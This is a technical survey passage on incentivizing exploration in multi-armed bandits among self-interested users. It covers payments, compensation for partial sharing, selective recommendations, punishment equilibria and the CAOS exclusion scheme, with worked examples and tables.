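A lottery works only if exploring is worthwhile for the person it picks. At a belief of 0.4, that person does better with the safe arm, and someone who chooses only once has no reason to try an arm that looks worse. To get these users to explore, a group or platform has to change the explorer's payoff, what users know, or what happens to users who don't contribute.

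### Paying for exploration

At a belief of 0.4, exploring lowers the explorer's expected total from 1.2 to 1.16 but raises each of the other nine users' totals to 1.36. If each of the nine paid the explorer 0.005, all ten would gain.

A platform can instead pay one-time users to explore. An online shop might offer a discount on a camera with few reviews. The payment has to cover the gap in expected payoff between the arm that looks best and the arm the platform wants the user to try. In the two-round example the gap is 0.1, and one such payment raises the expected payoff of every later user by 0.2.

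Peter Frazier and colleagues worked out how much learning a given budget can buy in *Incentivizing exploration* (2014). Let γ be the discount factor and OPT the total expected payoff the platform could achieve if it chose every arm itself. If payments may total at most b × OPT, the platform can guarantee a fraction ρ of OPT in every bandit problem when

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ,

and it can't when the left side is smaller. The next table applies the formula to a discount factor of 0.9.

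| Payments, as a share of OPT | Payoff the platform can guarantee, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

The worst cases behind these figures involve arms with a tiny chance of a very large reward. Suppose a safe arm pays 1 per round, and there are countless untested arms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 250,000 every round and otherwise paying nothing. An untested arm averages 0.25 per round, so the platform has to pay a user 0.75 to try one. Always playing the safe arm is worth 10 in total, while trying a new arm every round until one succeeds is worth 25. With a budget of 2.5, the platform can pay for exploration in a third of the rounds, which yields 15 in total, or 60% of 25.

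The platform can achieve the guarantee by deciding at random in each round whether to let the user choose freely or pay them to take the next step of a long-term plan. Because the plan advances only in paid rounds, the platform should plan as if it were less patient. If it pays in a third of the rounds, for example, it should use a discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.9.

Users also differ in how much they care about money. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives the example of a professional photographer, who is less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount. Someone who cares half as much about money relative to quality needs twice the payment. Han and colleagues show that better information about each user's attitude to money never weakens the guarantee, but that the approach fails if the platform sees the user's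 payoff but not which arm the user chose. A funding agency, for example, may not know whether a scientist pursued a risky idea or found the result by chance.

These models assume that users reason correctly from shared prior beliefs. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, Wang and Huang (2018) instead consider users who pick the arm with the best average reward so far. They look for rules that keep both regret and payments to users low.

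### Compensating users who share only some results

*Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2025) studies users who choose repeatedly and will share results from some arms but not others, like shoppers who would review office supplies but not adult diapers. Its algorithm, Balanced-ETC, keeps a list of the arms that the shared results have not yet ruled out. In each round, a user considers only the listed arms whose results they are willing to share, tries the one with the fewest shared results and broadcasts the payoff.

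The exception is when that arm already has too many shared results compared with the least-tested arm on the list. The user then plays the best-looking arm and shares nothing. Without this exception, if 99 users would share results from only one arm and a single user from another, the 99 would make thousands of useless tries while waiting for the one.

In simulations with ten arms whose mean rewards were 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, each user shared results from only one arm. The average user's regret over a million rounds fell towards zero as the group grew. But the worst-off user could have more regret than they would by learning alone, especially in small groups or when only one user would share each of the two best arms. That user has to test an arm for everybody, and elimination tries arms more often than UCB would.

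Shao and colleagues therefore add payments at the end. An organiser compensates users for every try of a bad arm and charges every user a fee for each shared result about it. The organiser doesn't know exactly how much worse the arm is but can estimate a range from the data. It bases the compensation on the top of the range and sets the fee well below the bottom, so that neither leaves a user worse off. With these payments, the worst-off user's regret in the simulations was almost zero.

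The wide margin makes the scheme hard to finance. In the simulations, the compensation for one result is about 3,600 times the fee for it, so the organiser needs at least that many users to break even. The organiser broke even at about 4,000 users.

The proven guarantees are weaker than the simulation results. For these ten arms, the guarantee that nobody loses by joining applies only to problems longer than about six million rounds. The bound on total regret includes a constant of about 10,900 per user, which is more than a lone user would lose in a million rounds. Shao and colleagues also assume that users report truthfully and follow the algorithm. The compensation for trying a bad arm usually exceeds the loss, so users could profit from extra tries, and somebody would have to check that they don't make them.

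### Hiding a few trials among good recommendations

A platform that knows more than each newcomer can sometimes get users to explore without paying them. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, derived the best disclosure policy for users who arrive one after another and choose once, assuming each arm always gives the same reward. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis extended the idea to noisy rewards. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) stresses that the platform must not tell users everything it knows, because they would then choose greedily.

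Suppose a familiar arm always pays 0.8 or always pays 0.4, and a new arm always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability in each case. The familiar arm's expected payoff is 0.6 and the new arm's is 0.5, so the first user picks the familiar arm. The platform sees the payoff, but the second user does not.

If the familiar arm's payoff was 0.4, the platform recommends the new arm, which is better on average. If it was 0.8, the new arm is worse on average, but the platform still wants to test it because its payoff might be 1. In that case, the platform recommends the new arm with probability ε and the familiar arm otherwise.

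A second user who gets a recommendation to try the new arm can't tell which case they are in. With probability 0.5 the familiar arm pays 0.4 and the recommendation gains them 0.1 on average. With probability 0.5ε the familiar arm pays 0.8 and it loses them 0.3. They comply if

0.5 × 0.1 ≥ 0.5ε × 0.3,

so ε can be as high as 1/3. A user whom the platform sends to the familiar arm can infer that it pays 0.8 and also complies.

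The third user will accept even more exploration. By then there is a 1/4 chance that the platform knows the new arm yields 1 and the familiar one 0.4, so following its recommendation gains the user 0.6. There is a 1/12 chance that the new arm yields 1 and the familiar one 0.8, for a gain of 0.2. The new arm is still untested with probability 1/3, and trying it then lowers the user's reward by 0.3 on average. Weighted by probability, the gains total about 0.167 and the loss is 0.1, so the third user follows the recommendation even if the platform always recommends the new arm when it is untested. From the fourth user on, everyone gets the better arm.

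| Expected payoff | Everyone sees all results | Users see only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second user | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Third user | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Each later user | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The second and third users do worse than they would with full disclosure, but no worse than with no information. The group as a whole is ahead from the sixth user on.

Slivkins describes a general version for noisy payoffs, which works in three steps:

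1. The platform recommends the familiar arm for a fixed number of rounds.
2. After that, in each round it explores with a small probability ε, letting any bandit algorithm it likes choose the arm.
3. In the remaining rounds it recommends the arm that looks best, given the initial results and those of the exploration rounds.

Users comply if ε is at most a third of the new arm's average estimated lead after the initial rounds, counting negative leads as zero. The platform has to check this only once, because more data can only raise that average. In the example, the rule limits ε to 1/60, well below the exact limit of 1/3.

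This slows learning. If the bandit algorithm's regret is of order √T, the platform's is of order √(T/ε), which is nearly eight times as large when ε is 1/60. The factor can be arbitrarily large, depending on users' prior beliefs.

The method also needs what Slivkins calls a "fighting chance", meaning that some results from the familiar arm could make the new one look better. The two-round example fails this test because everybody knows that the safe arm's reward is 0.6, so no result from it can make a risky arm with an average reward of 0.5 look better. A user advised to try the risky arm would know that they were being used to explore.

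In such cases the platform can pay for the first tries and then rely on recommendations. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) notes that the total payment then need not grow with the number of users. It cites a result by Sellke and Slivkins that users willingly follow Thompson sampling's recommendations once the platform has a moderate number of results for each arm.

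These methods require users to know how the platform's algorithm works, trust it and have no other way to see the results. A hotel platform can hardly hide a few trials among its recommendations if guests post reviews on another site. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* also mentions a more open approach, in which the platform chooses which past results each user sees, but the analysis of this approach assumes that users simply average those results.

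The method suits users who choose once. Users who choose repeatedly collect their own results, so the platform may lose its advantage. They may explore more among themselves if payoffs are private, as the section on encouragement showed, but that effect does not depend on designed recommendations.

### Threatening to stop exploring

Users who interact repeatedly can respond to one another's past behaviour. In the equilibria that Hörner and colleagues construct, a group is in either a normal or a punishment state. In the normal state, everyone explores full time until their belief that the risky arm is good falls to a low cut-off. If somebody plays safe when they should explore, the group moves to the punishment state, in which everyone plays safe unless they are almost certain that the risky arm is good. A public random draw decides when the group returns to the normal state.

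The threat is most effective when payoffs arrive as a noisy stream. Suppose users can revise their choices at intervals of length Δ, and the belief is just above the cut-off. A user who skips one interval saves an amount proportional to Δ. But noise moves the belief by an amount proportional to √Δ, which is much larger when Δ is small, so there is always a good chance that the belief is about to rise and exploration will continue. Hörner and colleagues show that staying in the normal state is worth at least on the order of Δ^(3/4), which, ignoring constants, is ten times Δ when Δ is 0.0001.

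As a result, users who can revise their choices often enough can get as close as they like to the cooperative optimum. In the earlier noisy example, ten users whose choices depended only on the belief stopped exploring when it fell to 0.303 and expected 1.198 each. With threats, they can continue almost to 0.127 and expect nearly 1.307 each.

When information comes from occasional successes, the threat to punish users who skip their share of exploring may be too weak. In the earlier example of five users and a good arm that succeeds five times as often as a bad one, but without the faint stream of noisy payoffs, the group should stop exploring when its belief that the arm is good falls to 0.27. A success at that point raises the belief to 0.65, and a lone user explores at any belief above 0.455. The group therefore can't credibly threaten to leave someone who skipped their share worse off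 than a lone user with a belief of 0.65.

In this case, threats can lower the stopping point only from 0.450 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium to 0.399. At a belief of 0.450, users gain nothing from pooling in that equilibrium, but with threats they get about half of the possible gain.

Exploration can be fully efficient only if, after a success at the efficient stopping point, users' belief that the arm is good is still low enough that a lone user would play safe. This condition always fails if a good arm succeeds at least N times as often as a bad one, where N is the number of users. Below that ratio, it holds if users are patient enough. If one success proves that the arm is good, threats can't move the stopping point, as explained earlier.

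The punishment also hurts the users who impose it, because the whole group stops learning. A single lapse triggers it, so it would be a poor way to manage thousands of drivers. Hörner and colleagues also prove that users still get only the solo optimum in the worst equilibrium, so being able to threaten punishment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Players in Hoelzemann and Klein's laboratory experiment took turns instead of using the best equilibrium.

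### Shutting out users who do not contribute

A group can make a more precise threat if it controls who sees its results. Barnea and colleagues use this in CAOS, short for "Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping". The group starts with a cooperative learning algorithm that it wants everyone to follow. In each round:

1. Every user calculates what they can expect from staying in the group. The calculation works backwards from the last round and assumes that the largest group whose members all gain from staying will continue.
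2. Anyone who expects no more from staying than from learning alone leaves for good and shares nothing further.
3. Everyone else plays the arm that the group's algorithm assigns to them.
4. They show each other which arm they played.
5. Those who played their assigned arm exchange payoffs. The group shuts out anyone who played something else.
6. Each remaining user forwards every payoff they have received to the others, so that all of them have the same information.

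Suppose three users play two rounds with a safe arm that pays 0.6 per round and three risky arms, each equally likely to pay 1 in both rounds or 0 in both. The group assigns each user a different risky arm in round one. A lone user would try one risky arm and expect a total of 1.3.

| Choice in round one | If everyone sees all payoffs | If only users who played their assigned arm see payoffs |
|---|---|---|
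| Assigned risky arm | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Safe arm | 1.50 | 1.20 |

If all three users share everything, each does better by playing safe in round one and using the others' results. Under CAOS, a user who plays safe learns nothing, so all three explore and each gets 1.45, the cooperative optimum.

The last step keeps users from gaining an advantage by telling different members different things. If Ann could send her payoff to Ben but not to Carol, Ben and Carol would have different beliefs and might disagree about whether to continue.

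Following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium because a user who breaks the rules has only their own results from then on, which is worse than staying, as shown in step 2. Barnea and colleagues also give a version that remains an equilibrium after somebody has broken the rules. Each round starts with everyone reporting whether they know of a past violation. At least two users know of any violation, so a single user can't conceal it. After any report, every user learns alone permanently, a severe response to what might be a mistake.

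If the cooperative algorithm gives every user the same arm, each user's regret under CAOS is no higher than if everyone had followed the algorithm. The earlier bounds for m cooperative users and K arms therefore also hold for self-interested users. These bounds are K log T/(mΔ) + K for UCB and roughly √(KT/m) + K for Thompson sampling.

Algorithms that give users different arms are riskier, because one user may have much higher regret than the others. Barnea and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks a random victim to do most of the exploring. If a user learning alone has a regret of 100 and the group has ten members, the victim's regret is 200 and everyone else's is about 22. The average is only 40, but the victim leaves as soon as they learn of their role. The algorithm then picks another victim, who also leaves, until everyone is learning alone.

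CAOS fails in the original two-round example for the same reason. The only explorer gets 1.3, no more than they would get alone, so they leave under step 2, as would every possible replacement. The public lottery does better in this example because it doesn't require the explorer to gain from the group.

For algorithms of this kind, Barnea and colleagues guarantee only that each user's regret is no higher than if they had the worst assignment in every round. Successive elimination does well by this standard, with a bound of K log T/(mΔ), because every arm still in use is nearly as good as the best. With m = 100 users, that is a hundredth of the bound for a lone user. Even a crude algorithm that keeps each user on one arm until the group settles on one has regret of order T^(2/3)(K/m)^(1/3), up to logarithms.

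The elimination bound averages 1/Δ over the users' prior beliefs, where Δ is the gap between the average payoffs of the best two arms. If each arm's average payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, near-ties are common enough to make this average infinite, so the bound for Thompson sampling is more useful.

Withholding results from users who don't explore is a stronger threat than refusing to explore. In the exponential example with ten users, an explorer at the cooperative cut-off gets back only a tenth of what they give up if everyone sees the results. If only explorers see them, staying in the group is worth ten times as much, which just covers the loss. Exclusion should therefore sustain exploration up to the efficient stopping point, although Barnea and colleagues' model has a fixed number of rounds and no discounting.

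The scheme makes strong assumptions. Users can prove which arms they played and what rewards they received, for example because the environment signs each result. They have the same prior beliefs, each arm is worth the same to all of them, and the group stays fixed until a known final round. Barnea and colleagues leave open what happens if users can misreport their results.

The calculation in step 1 also takes a lot of computation. A group of 100 has about 10^30 possible subgroups, and users have to consider how each might perform over the rest of the problem. A simpler version considers only two options, the full group or no group, and has the same regret guarantees. But one departure then ends the collaboration for everyone, and users still have to average over everything the group might observe later.

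### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone has to know | What someone has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for tries | How much worse the arm looks, and how much users care about money | That the user tried the arm |
| Compensating partial sharing | A range for how much worse each bad arm is | Truthful reports, correct tries and payment of fees |
| Recommendations | Users' prior beliefs and all past results | Secrecy about past results |
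| Threatening to stop exploring | The shared belief and everyone's past choices | The punishment, which users carry out themselves |
| Shutting out non-contributors | Prior beliefs, the final round and every member's results | Proof of arms and payoffs, and no leaks to outsiders |

Payments and recommendations work on users who choose only once, but threats work only on users who will be there later to face the consequences. Without secrecy, users would choose greedily instead of following recommendations, and under CAOS, outsiders could use the group's results for free. In the North Sea, news of drilling results reached rivals through contractors and shared staff, so even companies with a legal right to confidentiality would have had trouble keeping their results from others.

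The remedies also differ in how well they suit people who undervalue information. Many of the $8 players in Boyce and colleagues' experiment played safe even when nobody else was going to explore. A threat to withhold results would probably not have changed their choice, since they cared too little about results. A payment of slightly more than 50 cents would have made the urn the better choice immediately, whether or not they understood what the draws could teach them.
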